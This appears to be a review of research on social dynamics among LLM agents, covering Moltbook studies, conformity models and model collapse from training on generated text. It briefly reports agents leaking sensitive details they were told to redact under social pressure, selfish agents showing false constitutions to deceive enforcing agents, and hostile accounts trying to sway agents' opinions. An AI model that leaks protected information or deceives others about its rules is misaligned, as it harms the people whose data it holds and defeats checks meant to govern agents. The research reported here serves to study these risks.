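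In the mean-field equation, a deployment can be represented as a temporary change in h. Suppose β = 1.5 and a society has settled at a balance of +0.86. If a new system lowers h from 0 to −0.20 for a time, the balance falls but recovers once h returns to 0. If the system lowers h to −0.22 for long enough, the balance becomes negative and settles at −0.86 after h returns to 0. With β = 0.5, the society recovers from a temporary change of any size. A harmful effect during deployment is therefore weak evidence of lock-in, because it would occur in both societies. An effect that persists after the system is removed would be stronger evidence.

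One of the paper's scenarios concerns radiologists who train with AI annotations and gradually lose the ability to read scans unaided. If a hospital then withdrew the AI, its doctors would not immediately recover that skill. This is a plausible case of lock-in, but the paper reports no experiment in which a deployed system moves a society from one equilibrium to another. The scenario also doesn't imply that most deployments carry this risk, since a society might have only one equilibrium, or a deployment might move it from a bad one to a better one.

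### When a population resists invasion

So far the agents' decision rules have stayed the same. If agents with successful rules multiply, the mix of rules changes too. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) models an economy of farms run by AI agents. Each farm grows hops or barley, trades with a farm that grows the other, and brews beer. It gives some to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Each agent follows a constitution, a short list of written principles, and farms that invest more spread their constitutions to more new farms.

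Telling agents to share is not enough to make sharing last. If sharing farms give half their beer to humans, a selfish farm with the same harvest expands twice as fast. Chassang therefore considers enforcers, which share with humans and refuse to trade with certain other farms. In the strictest version, enforcers trade only with farms as restrictive as themselves.

In a simplified case, a share p of the farms are enforcers, who give away half their beer, and the rest are selfish. Farms meet at random, and a trade gives each side one unit of beer. Enforcers trade only with each other, so each invests 0.5p on average. Selfish farms can therefore trade only with other selfish farms, and each invests 1 − p on average. Enforcers grow faster if 0.5p is greater than 1 − p, which is true when they make up more than two-thirds of the population.

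Both rules can therefore resist a few invaders. A rule that does so in a very large population has what Chassang calls deterministic evolutionary stability. Stochastic evolutionary stability is a stricter test, based on which rule a finite population follows most of the time in the long run as new mutants keep appearing. In the simplified case, selfish mutants can take over once they exceed one-third of the farms, while enforcers need two-thirds to take over from selfish farms. A selfish takeover is much more likely, so in the long run the population will mostly be selfish. Chassang finds the same weakness in the full model, where strict enforcement has deterministic but not stochastic stability.

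The proposed remedy is a pragmatic enforcer, who shares, and excludes others, only when enforcers form a large enough majority. In the simplified case, with a threshold of 70%, such farms behave like selfish ones below the threshold and do not fall behind them, then grow faster than them above it. However, humans receive nothing until the enforcers regain their majority.

Pragmatic enforcers pass the stochastic test if they are specified appropriately. Chassang also ran simulations in which language models interpreted and revised the constitutions, but the results only partly confirmed the theory. Simple altruism disappeared quickly. Strict enforcement lasted longer but then collapsed steeply, as one would expect if it depends on a large majority. Pragmatic enforcement sustained more sharing, and for longer, than the other constitutions.

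Every form of enforcement in the model requires agents to see each other's constitutions before they trade. If a selfish agent could show a false constitution, enforcers would trade with it and lose their advantage. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that competition will produce cooperation without deliberate design, partly because interactions between deployed systems are often anonymous.

### Whether two options and a fixed prompt are representative

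Agents in the conformity experiments choose between exactly two answers, while agents on a forum can also qualify an opinion, propose a new one or change the subject. Having only two options probably makes lasting majorities more likely. Suppose an agent's probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(3x), where x is the share of agents who already hold it. With two options, this is the same as β = 1.5, and a small lead grows by half each round. With ten options, a small lead shrinks to 0.3 of its size each round, and the population stays evenly divided.

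Agents can agree even when they have many options, as Flint Ashery and colleagues' agents did when they settled on one of 26 letters. But the game rewarded matching, and the agents copied their partners after almost every failure. An agent writing a forum post usually gains nothing by repeating the previous post exactly.

The wording of the prompt seems to affect the values of β and h more than the form of the curve. De Marzo and colleagues tried five introductions to their list of opinions, and the tanh curve fitted with all five. But β and h changed enough that some opinion pairs could have two stable states under one introduction and only one under another. The test was narrow, because all five prompts included the list and required a single answer.

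Bin Tareaf made larger changes with twelve small open models. Ten formed conventions in the standard naming game, the only result in the study that met its criteria for robustness. Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when its persona was written as a sentence, but in none when the same persona was laid out as a table. Llama 3.1 never formed one in the standard version but always did when given a self-interested persona. Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping threshold for seven of the models, and none fell within the human range of 21–25%. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their thresholds may not apply elsewhere. The results do show that a threshold measured with one model and prompt layout does not reliably predict the threshold with another.

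A more important difference between these experiments and an open-ended environment is what else the agent reads. In the conformity study, the agent had almost no information besides the list of opinions. It had no arguments, facts or earlier views of its own. On Moltbook, a post is a tiny part of what an agent reads, which could weaken conformity, but a trending page could strengthen it by showing mostly one side.

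Researchers could measure this directly by giving an agent its full context, varying only the share of visible posts that support a position, and recording how often its reply agrees. If the resulting curve is steep enough for m = tanh(βm + h) to have three solutions, two stable states are likely. This inference depends on all agents being alike and seeing the same posts, so repeated runs of whole open-ended societies from different starting points would be a stronger test.

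## What agent-only platforms and simulated societies show

Researchers have run one open-ended agent society ten times from the same starting point, but most of the evidence about such societies comes from Moltbook, which has run only once. To support the claim that the data distribution is unstable, researchers have to show that the distribution of votes, words or contacts keeps changing and that the agents' interaction causes the change.

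### Who was acting on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, and that by 31 January the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day. The security company Wiz then discovered that the site's database was open to anyone. About 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that the exposed system also let people post as any agent.

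The breach forced the site offline for about 44 hours, until 3 February. The restart reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

Li used timing to estimate how much of the activity came from people. Most of the agents run on software that activates them on a schedule, so an agent should post at fairly regular intervals unless its owner intervenes, which can happen at any time. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is 0 for an agent that posts exactly every four hours. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and agents above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%), and left the other 29.9% unclassified.

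Both cut-offs can misclassify an agent that runs without human intervention. If an agent posts with probability q each time it wakes, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − q), so an agent that posts on half of its wake-ups scores 0.71 and does not count as autonomous. The shutdown may have caused larger errors. An agent with 19 intervals of four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of 1.45, and would count as human-influenced if the calculation included the gap. As the main check on the method, Li reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Agents with attentive owners probably did return first, but the gap could make any agent that posted before and after the shutdown look irregular.

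The percentages are therefore rough, but other evidence points to heavy human involvement. Li traced six viral phenomena, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, acting within a second of each other, wrote 32% of all comments until the platform intervened. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that 54.8% of posts fell within six peak hours of the day, compared with 25% if posts were spread evenly. The peak may reflect when owners were awake or the schedules they had set. In the same study, the median time between an agent's first and last observed activity was only 2.48 minutes, so the population's membership was constantly changing.

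Most of the studies discussed here use data from January and February, before Meta acquired the site, so they describe its first weeks and are a poor guide to how it works today.

### What the karma test can show

Ng and colleagues tested for distributional instability, the subject of their Proposition 4, in Moltbook data from 31 January to 8 February 2026. The data cover about 39,700 agents and 2.1 million posts. The post count probably includes comments, because The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* describes a very similar dataset from another study as containing roughly 290,000 posts and more than 1.8 million comments by nearly 39,000 authors.

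Ng and colleagues compared the distribution of karma scores on each day with the distribution on the next. Let F_t(x) be the share of agents with a score of at most x on day t. For whole-number scores, the Wasserstein-1 distance adds up the gaps between the two days,

W₁ = Σ_x |F_{t+1}(x) − F_t(x)|,

and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic takes the largest gap,

D = max_x |F_{t+1}(x) − F_t(x)|.

W₁ is measured in karma points, so a distance of 1 means that turning one distribution into the other requires moving probability by an average of one point. D, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, lies between 0 and 1, and the test gives the probability of a D at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. The distributions differed consistently from one day to the next, which Ng and colleagues interpret as endogenous drift that continues without external shocks.

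But *MoltNet* defines karma as cumulative, so steady voting keeps W₁ above zero even if nobody's behaviour changes. Other ordinary events can have the same effect. The table starts from 1,000 agents, half with a score of 0 and half with a score of 10.

| What happens overnight | W₁ | D |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent gains 1 point | 1 | 0.5 |
| One agent with 10 points gains 1,000 more | 1 | 0.001 |
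| 250 new agents join with a score of 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the first row, agents vote at a steady rate. In the second, somebody may be inflating one account, and in the third, the site is recruiting. All three can happen without one agent influencing what another does.

Moltbook's scores are also so unequal that a few accounts can dominate W₁. Among the agents with positive karma in *MoltNet*'s data, the median score was 5 and the highest was 14,626,611. Reaching that total by ordinary voting would take about 99 upvotes from each of the 148,000 agents in the dataset, so automated voting seems likely. If researchers collected such an account on one day and missed it on the next, the omission alone would produce a W₁ of about 368 for a population of 39,700.

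Extreme scores hardly affect D, but with this many agents the test detects very small changes. For two samples of 39,700, a gap of about one percentage point is significant at the 5% level. The difference would be significant if 2% of the agents received their first upvote on a given day. The standard test also assumes independent samples, but many of the same agents appear on both days with most of their old karma.

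Two outside events, the shutdown and the login reset, also interrupted activity at the start of the nine days. Operators could also change the scores by changing the site's instructions. *Form Without Function* concludes that posting volume, comment rates, spam and upvote rates shifted when the instructions changed, and that hard constraints changed behaviour overnight while agents largely ignored softer guidance.

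A better test would compare the karma gained per day by a fixed group of agents that were active throughout. It would also need a baseline, because a finite sample from a stationary system varies from day to day. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) used one in an experiment where people bid karma for a shared resource. Participants could only pass karma to each other, so the total stayed constant and a stationary distribution was possible. The researchers measured W₁ between successive rounds and compared it with the average variation in simulated equilibrium play. For the human players, this distance stayed around 1, which the paper describes as relatively small. For Moltbook, a researcher could randomly split one day's agents into two halves and measure the distance between their gains. A distance between days would be evidence of drift only if it clearly exceeded this baseline.

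Ng and colleagues also tested interaction more directly by regressing each agent's change in karma on its neighbours' earlier karma, with neighbours defined by who replied to whom. The slopes were nonzero and varied over time. Because this test uses changes in karma, steady accumulation alone is less likely to explain the result. But agents that reply to each other are often in the same busy threads, where the same visitors vote for all of them, so their scores can rise together without one agent affecting another. The karma tests leave little doubt that scores changed every day during the first weeks, but they don't show that interaction between agents was the cause.

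### Stable averages and changing words

The text of posts is closer than karma to what agents on the forum read. In the socialisation study, Li and colleagues converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the embeddings of each day's posts. After the first few days, the averages for different days were almost identical in direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1, although individual posts stayed very different from one another. Li and colleagues say the site is in "dynamic equilibrium".

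The vocabulary did keep changing. Each day some phrases of one to five words appeared for the first time and others appeared for the last time, and both rates levelled off well above zero. This turnover is weak evidence of drift because a writer with fixed habits also produces new five-word phrases every day. A phrase can also seem to have died out simply because the records end.

The stable averages are weaker evidence of a stationary distribution than they appear. If every embedding has length 1, the average similarity between the posts of two days equals the dot product of the two daily averages. Both of the study's main measures therefore depend only on the averages and cannot detect a change in the distribution that leaves the averages the same.

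For example, suppose that embeddings are arrows of length 1 on a flat page. On Monday, half the posts point 60° to the left of north and half point 60° to the right. On Tuesday, three-quarters point north and a quarter point south. Both days have the same average, an arrow of length 0.5 pointing north, although no post on Tuesday resembles any post on Monday. Li and colleagues also measured how close each post was to its ten nearest neighbours on the same day. The distribution of these distances hardly changed either, but it wouldn't change in the example, because each post's nearest neighbours are identical to it on both days. Such exact cancellation is improbable on a real forum. Given all three measures, a large shift in content is unlikely in the data Li and colleagues analysed, but smaller shifts are possible.

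The socialisation study's data also seem to lack most of the largest shift recorded on the site. On 9 February, according to *MoltNet*, agents published 356,389 posts for a token-trading system called mbc-20, each with a machine-readable tag. These posts made up 96% of everything published that day, compared with about 36% over the rest of the month. They outnumber all the posts in the study's dataset, as The Decoder describes it. A finding of stability can therefore depend on which posts a researcher collects and how the data are cleaned. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) filters out spam, which makes its dataset more useful for many purposes but less suitable for measuring how much the site's actual content changed.

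*Agents in the Wild*, another early description of the site, divides its first days into tribal bonding, institution building and, from the fifth day, a "stable society". The flood came about a week after that society was supposed to have stabilised, which casts doubt on the description.

Other agents noticed the tokens and wrote about them. *MoltNet* found 886 posts that discussed them in forums devoted to other subjects. Of these, 305 were complaints, including some from forums that the token posts had never reached. This is fairly good evidence that one group's output changed what others wrote, although owners could have prompted some complaints. The cause of the flood of token posts is less clear. Agents may have copied each other, or owners may have told them to collect tokens, and *MoltNet*'s counts fit both explanations.

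### Whether votes and partners change what agents write

Two studies of the same forum seem to disagree about whether agents respond to feedback. Li and colleagues concluded that agents ignore it, while *MoltNet* concluded that they respond strongly to it.

Li and colleagues first measured how much each agent's posts changed over time. For each agent with at least ten posts, they compared the average embedding of the first half of its posts with that of the second half. The drift was modest, and smaller for agents that posted more. Agents did not drift in a common direction, and they were as likely to move away from the site's overall average as towards it.

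One study tested the effect of feedback by splitting an agent's history into consecutive windows, for instance of ten posts, and picking out the 30% of posts with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest in each window. If votes teach agents what to write, the next window should be closer to the high-scoring posts and further from the low-scoring ones. Repeating the calculation with randomly shuffled scores showed how much apparent learning would arise by chance. The real and shuffled results were almost the same, and both centred on zero.

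The test for partners was similar. After an agent commented on a post, its later posts were no more similar to that post than its earlier ones had been. The result was much the same for random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on.

*MoltNet* instead found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated the share of its posts that came afterwards. For agents with more than 5 karma, this share tended to be above one half, which *MoltNet* attributes to the reward. But older posts have had longer to collect votes, and attention on Moltbook was greatest soon after the site opened. If an agent writes ten posts at a constant rate and its second gets the most votes for either of these reasons, eight of the ten come later even though the votes had no effect on its posting. A shuffled baseline like the one in the socialisation study would partly correct for this.

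*MoltNet* also reports that posts moved away from an agent's stated persona after its most upvoted post. But similarity to the persona was falling anyway, from an average of 0.509 after an agent's first day to 0.476 after its seventh, so the posts after any chosen post would tend to be less similar than those before it. The personas also described the agents' writing poorly. Only 5.8% of posts were significantly closer to their author's persona than to a random one, and 5% of random pairings would pass the same threshold by chance.

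The evidence that votes shape content is thus weaker than *MoltNet*'s summary suggests, and the socialisation study's controls make its negative result more convincing. Both findings could still be true. An agent might post more often after a success without changing its subject, or stop following its persona without its posts becoming more like those others had upvoted.

The negative result also covers only lasting influence. Li and colleagues compared, for example, the 20 posts before a comment with the 20 after it. If reading a post raised the similarity of the agent's next post by 0.2 and left the other 19 unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.01. Most Moltbook agents keep little from one session to the next, so one would expect brief effects. *Got a Secret?* (2026) shows how strong a brief effect can be. Its simulated agents were explicitly told to redact sensitive details but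 leaked them under adversarial social pressure. In an extreme case, an agent that had seen posts treating disclosure as normal revealed sensitive details in 27 of 29 pieces of writing. *Got a Secret?* concludes that agents can be influenced by a community's norms without internalising them.

On Moltbook, a post's influence seems to fade quickly down a thread. Li, in the timing study, estimated that the characteristics of an opening post halve after 0.58 levels of replies in threads that people seeded and 0.72 levels in threads that autonomous agents started. About 30% and 38% would then remain after one level, and 93.8% of comments are direct replies to a post. If influence faded this quickly along every route between agents, feedback would be weak and disturbances would die away. But a trending page can show the same post to thousands of agents at once.

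The studies also differ in whether they measure how alike posts are or how much posts change over time. Krishnan (2026), in *Moltbook vs. Reddit*, found that 36.3% of messages in an early Moltbook sample had an exact duplicate, against 0.29% in a Reddit sample with messages of similar length. *Form Without Function* reports a uniform vocabulary and a sycophantic tone, and attributes them to the underlying models because they persisted when the instructions changed. A forum that repeats the same things every day can be very repetitive without drifting. A forum can also contain many duplicates and still have a low average similarity between posts, as Li and colleagues found, if the copies come from many different templates.

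### Ten runs of the same society

Moltbook can't be restarted, so nobody knows which parts of its history would happen again. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* addresses this problem with the closed world of fifty agents described earlier. The researchers ran it ten times from the same starting conditions, for about 700 hours in total, and saved copies of every agent along the way. They questioned the copies outside the running world so that the questions could not affect it.

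In all ten runs, contact narrowed to a few lasting pairs. The researchers recorded every hour whether each pair was in contact, and called a pair sustained after seven consecutive hours of contact. From one hour to the next, a pair that had been in contact for fewer than seven hours stopped with probability 0.565 and became sustained with probability 0.042. A sustained pair stayed in contact with probability 0.814, and a pair that was out of contact resumed with probability 0.014.

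These rates define a Markov chain. If they stayed constant, and every pair had been in contact at least once, the chain would approach a stationary distribution with about 97% of pairs silent, 2% in short contact and 0.5% in sustained contact. About six of the 1,225 possible pairs would be in sustained contact at any time. Each would stay that way for about another five hours on average, so the pairs would keep changing while their number stayed roughly the same. The calculation is only an illustration, because a pair is more likely to keep talking the longer it has already talked, and the rates come from a few days of simulated life.

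Of 37 measures of the society, such as the density of contacts and the rate at which contact between pairs became sustained, 32 were stable from run to run. The agents' data were still not stationary, because the number of contacts fell steeply within each run. But the data changed in a similar way every time, so a developer who had watched a few runs could allow for the change in advance.

Some of the same pairs also formed in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain. Which agents pair up therefore depends partly on the population and only partly on chance events in each run. This result is less general than the others, because with different models or sets of personas, the same pairs did not form more often than sociability alone would predict. Networks of agents built on Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air also had more connections than those built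 on the original model, Qwen3.5, so a company that replaced the model behind its agents might get a different social structure.

The researchers then swapped memories between saved agents. An agent given another's memories moved about 60% of the way towards that agent's behaviour, slightly further than when the researchers swapped persona prompts. In this world, where agents kept written memories, those memories affected behaviour as much as the persona prompts did. On Moltbook, where most agents remember little, Li and colleagues found almost no lasting adaptation. Memory is a plausible reason for the difference, though the two populations also differ in many other ways.

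The exchange shows that memories change behaviour, but an agent writes its own memories, and some of their content would be the same whoever its partners were. Agents might also contact fewer others over time for reasons unrelated to their partners, for example because their context fills up with earlier activity. Separating these causes requires a group of agents that can't see each other, which none of the ten runs included.

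### A feed with a control group

Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, included such a group. Each trial had 12 agents with personas and balanced starting opinions on a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI-written content. Over six rounds, the agents wrote short posts, updated their opinions and voted on each other's posts. Agents in the control condition saw only the topic, while those in the feed condition also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the agents' likes. The researchers fixed the design and analysis in advance, then ran 448 trials with seven open-weight models.

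The similarity in wording of the final posts was measured with TF-IDF, which represents a post by the words it contains and gives more weight to words that few other posts use. The cosine similarity of two posts is 0 if they share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. The feed raised the average similarity by 0.008 in the four smaller models and by 0.011 in the three larger ones. The 95% interval excluded zero in both groups, and the average effect was positive for every topic. In one small model, Gemma 4 E4B, the feed slightly reduced similarity.

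The effect is small, but it is the clearest evidence here that seeing each other's output changes the distribution of what agents write. The control agents had the same models, personas and topics, so shared training can't explain the difference. But the experiment changed exposure to posts and ranking together, so it doesn't show how much the ranking contributed. It also compares only the final round, so it can't show whether the agents' language had settled by then or was still converging.

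Agents' wording can become more similar without their opinions converging, since two agents can use nearly the same words to argue opposite sides of whether labels protect readers. Among the smaller models, the feed reduced the share of agents that kept to the opposing side by 3.9 percentage points, mostly because of one model, Qwen 3.5 4B. Among the larger models, the reduction was 1.0 point, and the interval included zero.

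The main test of manipulation compared one hostile account that posted an argument in every round with four hostile accounts that posted their own versions of it. In both conditions, each ordinary agent saw exactly one hostile post per round. On an opinion scale from −3 to 3, the four accounts moved agents 0.057 more than the single account in the smaller models and 0.040 less in the larger ones. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, so spreading an argument over several accounts had no reliable advantage when exposure was equal. The experiment deliberately excluded the wider reach that four accounts can often have on a real forum. In the conformity experiments, by contrast, extra stubborn agents made up a larger share of the opinions that everyone saw.

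Usman and Williamson also report a measurement problem that affects the Moltbook studies. In their exploratory trials, a keyword search found no agent repeating a piece of misinformation, although some had closely paraphrased it. Embeddings found the paraphrases but could not distinguish agreement from rebuttal, and two language models used to classify the agents' positions agreed on only 43.6% of cases. Li and colleagues and *MoltNet* both rely on the same small embedding model. Their similarity scores might have changed little even if Moltbook's agents had gradually shifted from supporting an idea to attacking it.

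### A design that isolates interaction

Running several populations in parallel can show more than running a single one. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) adapts an earlier experiment on human music listeners. Agents choose from 48 songs and may recommend up to four. In one condition they decide independently, and in the influence conditions each agent belongs to one of eight separate "worlds". The study calculates each song's market share, meaning its fraction of all recommendations, and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each world's shares are from those under independent choice. Because the independent agents provide the baseline, preferences that all the agents learned in training don't count as influence.

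The average divergence does not show whether the worlds moved in the same direction. Suppose there are two songs, each with 50% of the recommendations when agents choose independently. Each world has a divergence of 0.28 bits whether the first song reaches 80% in all eight worlds, or 80% in four and 20% in the other four. In the first case interaction has a predictable effect, while in the second the outcome depends on history. Researchers also have to compare the worlds with each other to tell these cases apart.

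Comparing forum agents that see a feed with agents that see nothing would still mix two effects. Reading posts can change an agent's writing even if the posts never respond to it, and a live feed also lets agents affect what they later read. A third group could separate these effects by reading a recorded feed from another population, matched in length, timing and kind of content. The difference between the recorded-feed and no-feed groups would measure exposure, and the difference between the live-feed and recorded-feed groups would measure feedback. All three groups would need the same models, instructions, memory and fixed membership, and each would need many runs.

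The runs would also have to be long enough to distinguish a one-time adjustment from continuing change. Suppose the text in both the live and the recorded groups changes quickly for ten days, and then the day-to-day change falls to the level of sampling noise. The live group may have ended up with a different distribution, but that distribution appears to have settled. It would be unstable only if the live group kept changing more than the recorded group for as long as the researchers watched. If the recorded feed itself changes over time, both groups will follow it, so only the additional change in the live group counts.

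The operators of a platform like Moltbook could run a version of this on a live site by randomly assigning new agents to separate copies of the forum. Some copies would have a live feed and others a recording, but all would have the same instructions. Owners would still intervene, but random assignment would spread their influence evenly across the groups on average.

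## Whether the drift enters the models through training

Nobody retrained the models in these simulated societies on what the agents wrote. If developers train on such text, its influence can outlast any agent's context window. Experiments leave little doubt that training on generated text changes later models, often by making their output less varied. How much they change depends heavily on what else is in the training data.

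### How rare material disappears

The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024). The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then had it write a continuation of every passage in the training set. They trained the next model only on those continuations and repeated the process for nine generations.

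The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real articles, which is lower when the model gives the actual text a higher probability. Fine-tuning on real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text then raised it by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In a second set of runs, the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation and trained for ten passes instead of five. Those models degraded only slightly.

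Shumailov and colleagues named this process model collapse. In its early stage, models lose rare material. In its late stage, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. The paper attributes this to three kinds of error:

- **Statistical approximation error** comes from finite samples. A topic that makes up 1% of a forum's posts has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100.
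- **Functional expressivity error** arises when a model cannot represent the distribution. A single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks will put its own peak between them, where there may be hardly any data.
- **Functional approximation error** comes from the training procedure, which may miss the best available model even with unlimited data.

If a model reproduces the frequencies in its sample, a topic that drops out can never return. Eventually only one topic is left, and each topic's chance of being the last equals its original share. With two equally common topics, losing one takes about 140 generations on average if each generation has 100 posts, and about 14,000 if each has 10,000. In a large training set, sampling error alone therefore removes common material very slowly, although it can remove something very rare in a single generation.

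The Wikipedia models degraded much faster than that. One likely reason is that the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random. This method makes output less varied even if the model is perfect, so the experiment may overstate how quickly ordinary sampled text would degrade later models.

### A worked example with a bell curve

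The simplest case that we can calculate exactly is a normal distribution with variance 1. In each generation, a developer draws 100 examples from the current model and fits a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the examples from their own mean. Because the examples are, on average, slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, the expected estimate is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n, where n is the sample size. After t generations, the expected variance is

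(1 − 1/n)^t.

With n = 100, each generation multiplies the variance by 0.99, so about 37% is left after 100 generations. The mean also drifts from its original value. Its expected squared error after 100 generations is 0.63, equal to the variance the model has lost.

A developer could correct the estimate by multiplying it by 100/99, which keeps the expected variance at 1. Shumailov and colleagues use this correction and prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. Both are true because errors multiply over the generations. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall, for example, leaves the variance at 99% of its starting value. After 100 generations with the correction, half of all runs have a variance below about 0.36, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 1. Without the correction, half are below about 0.13, much lower than the average of 0.37. *A Probabilistic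 Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that typical runs matter more than averages, since developers of large language models usually train one sequence of models and lack the resources to average over many.

A steady supply of original data stops the decline. Suppose each example has a 10% chance of being a fresh draw from the original distribution, and the model's variance has fallen to v. The next expected variance is then at least 0.99(0.1 + 0.9v). Even if v were 0, the next model would have a variance of about 0.1, so the model can't stay at zero. If g is the share of original data, the expected variance settles at

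1 − 1/[n − (n − 1)(1 − g)²].

| Share of fresh original data | Expected variance after 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a share of 1%, the developer adds only one original example per generation on average, and yet two-thirds of the variance survives indefinitely.

### Replacing data or accumulating it

Most of these calculations assume that developers throw away the old training set each time. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) compares this "replace" procedure with "accumulate", in which developers add new data to the old. Accumulation is usually considered more realistic, and it gives a very different result.

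Suppose the pool starts with 100 original examples and each generation adds 100 generated ones. The batch from generation t makes up 1/t of the pool when it arrives, so it adds about 1/t² as much squared error to the mean as the first batch. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's. The expected variance stays above 98% of its original value, even with no new original examples. Turgeman and Tirer prove a slightly looser limit of twice the first model's error for batches of any size.

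They also consider what happens when each new batch mixes real and generated examples and developers can't tell them apart. The fitted distribution converges to the true one exactly when

Σ_t g_t · (size of batch t / size of the pool after adding it) = ∞,

where g_t is the real share of batch t. With equal batches, the terms are roughly g_t/t. Any constant real share is enough, because the sum of 1/t has no limit. A share that itself falls like 1/t is too little, because the sum of 1/t² is finite.

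Convergence can be so slow, however, that a guarantee of it is of little use to someone training the next model. As long as less than half of each batch is generated, the error falls at the same rate as with real data alone, and halving the squared error takes about twice as many examples. When 90% of each batch is generated, halving it takes about 32 times as many.

The result also does not hold for every kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs families of distributions that maximum likelihood learns correctly from real data but that collapse quickly when generated data accumulate. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds in simulations that accumulation helps when every generation adds the same number of examples, but not always when the number grows. Some models drift in the opposite direction from the bell curve. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse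 in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the distribution of a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, gradually spread out when the model was retrained with 10% fresh data in each round. In the bell-curve example, the same share of fresh data preserved 95% of the variance, but that example contains only sampling error, whereas a neural network also makes the other two kinds of error.

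According to *Context Collapse* (2026), researchers have proved that even 0.1% synthetic data can be enough to halt progress in generalisation. This is compatible with the results on accumulation, because it concerns whether more data keeps improving a model, not whether successive models get worse. Suppose someone estimates an average from data in which 0.1% of the values are too high by 10. This makes the estimate too high by 0.01, and collecting more data will neither remove that error nor increase it. *Position* (2025) argues that fears of model collapse are exaggerated and counts eight definitions of the term in the research, some of which conflict.

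### A collapsed distribution can stand still

Loss of diversity is also different from instability, though the two are easy to confuse. If every example in a training set is the same and the model learns to produce only that example, the next training set will be identical, so the distribution is stationary even though it has no diversity left.

A model can also keep all its diversity and still drift indefinitely. In the bell-curve example, if the developer fixes the variance at 1 and refits only the mean, using 100 examples per generation, each generation adds 0.01 to the mean's expected squared error. That error reaches 1 after 100 generations and 100 after 10,000. The following table compares this case with the others, using the same number of examples per generation.

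| Training data | Spread of the output | Long-run movement |
|---|---|---|
| latest output only, mean and variance refitted | shrinks to zero | stops |
| latest output only, variance fixed at 1 | stays at 1 | wanders without limit |
| latest output plus 10% fresh original data | settles at about 0.95 | fluctuates around the original mean |
| all earlier data kept, no new original data | stays above 0.98 | slows down and stops slightly off the original mean |

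Only the model in the second row has no stationary distribution, because its mean can drift without limit. A developer who monitors only the diversity of a model's output could miss such drift, and output that has stopped changing could come from a collapsed model.

### Models that train on each other

On a shared web, a model's training data include the output of other companies' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) studies this in a setting where several developers each have private data and share a set of public human data. In every generation, the developers publish text from their models, and each then trains on a mixture of the original data and everyone's published text.

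The simplest version of their model has one number per developer. Let a_k be the estimate that developer k would get from private data alone, and g the share of training data that is original. Then

θ_k,t = g·a_k + (1 − g) · (average of all the models in round t − 1).

With two developers, private estimates of 0 and 10, and g = 0.5, the models move to 2.5 and 7.5 after one round and stay there. Whether this shift is welcome depends on why the models differed. If the true value is 5, each model has halved its error by learning indirectly from data it never had access to. If the private estimates differed because the two companies serve different users, the same shift has homogenised the models, erasing half of a real difference.

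In the general case, a matrix M_t records how much each model's expected estimate depends on each original dataset, and it follows

M_t = P + Q·M_{t−1}.

P contains the weights on original data, and Q contains the weights on published output. If the spectral radius of Q is below 1, M_t converges to (I − Q)⁻¹P, where I is the identity matrix. In the one-number version, the spectral radius is 1 − g, so any constant share of original data is enough for M_t to converge. Without original data, the variance of the estimates grows in proportion to the number of generations, as in the second row of the table above.

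Vu and colleagues then trained three copies of OPT-350m for 15 generations, one specialising in general science questions, one in school mathematics and one in school science. Without generated data, one model had a loss of around 3 on another's task, compared with around 2 for the specialist (lower is better). When half the training data was generated, its loss also fell to about 2, and the models performed very similarly on each task. Some of this gain may have come from real questions rather than from the other models. The researchers prompted each model with questions from its own private dataset, so the published text probably included those questions as well as the generated answers.

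In this setup, every model learns from every other. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) instead allows any pattern of learning and draws it as a network, with an arrow from each source to each model that trains on it. A source is stable if it never changes, such as a supply of natural data or a frozen model. A group of models that train only on each other, with no path leading in from a stable source, will collapse. Any model that learns from that group, directly or through other models, will also collapse, even if nearly all its own data are natural. In one of the paper's examples, adding a single arrow makes every model in the network collapse.

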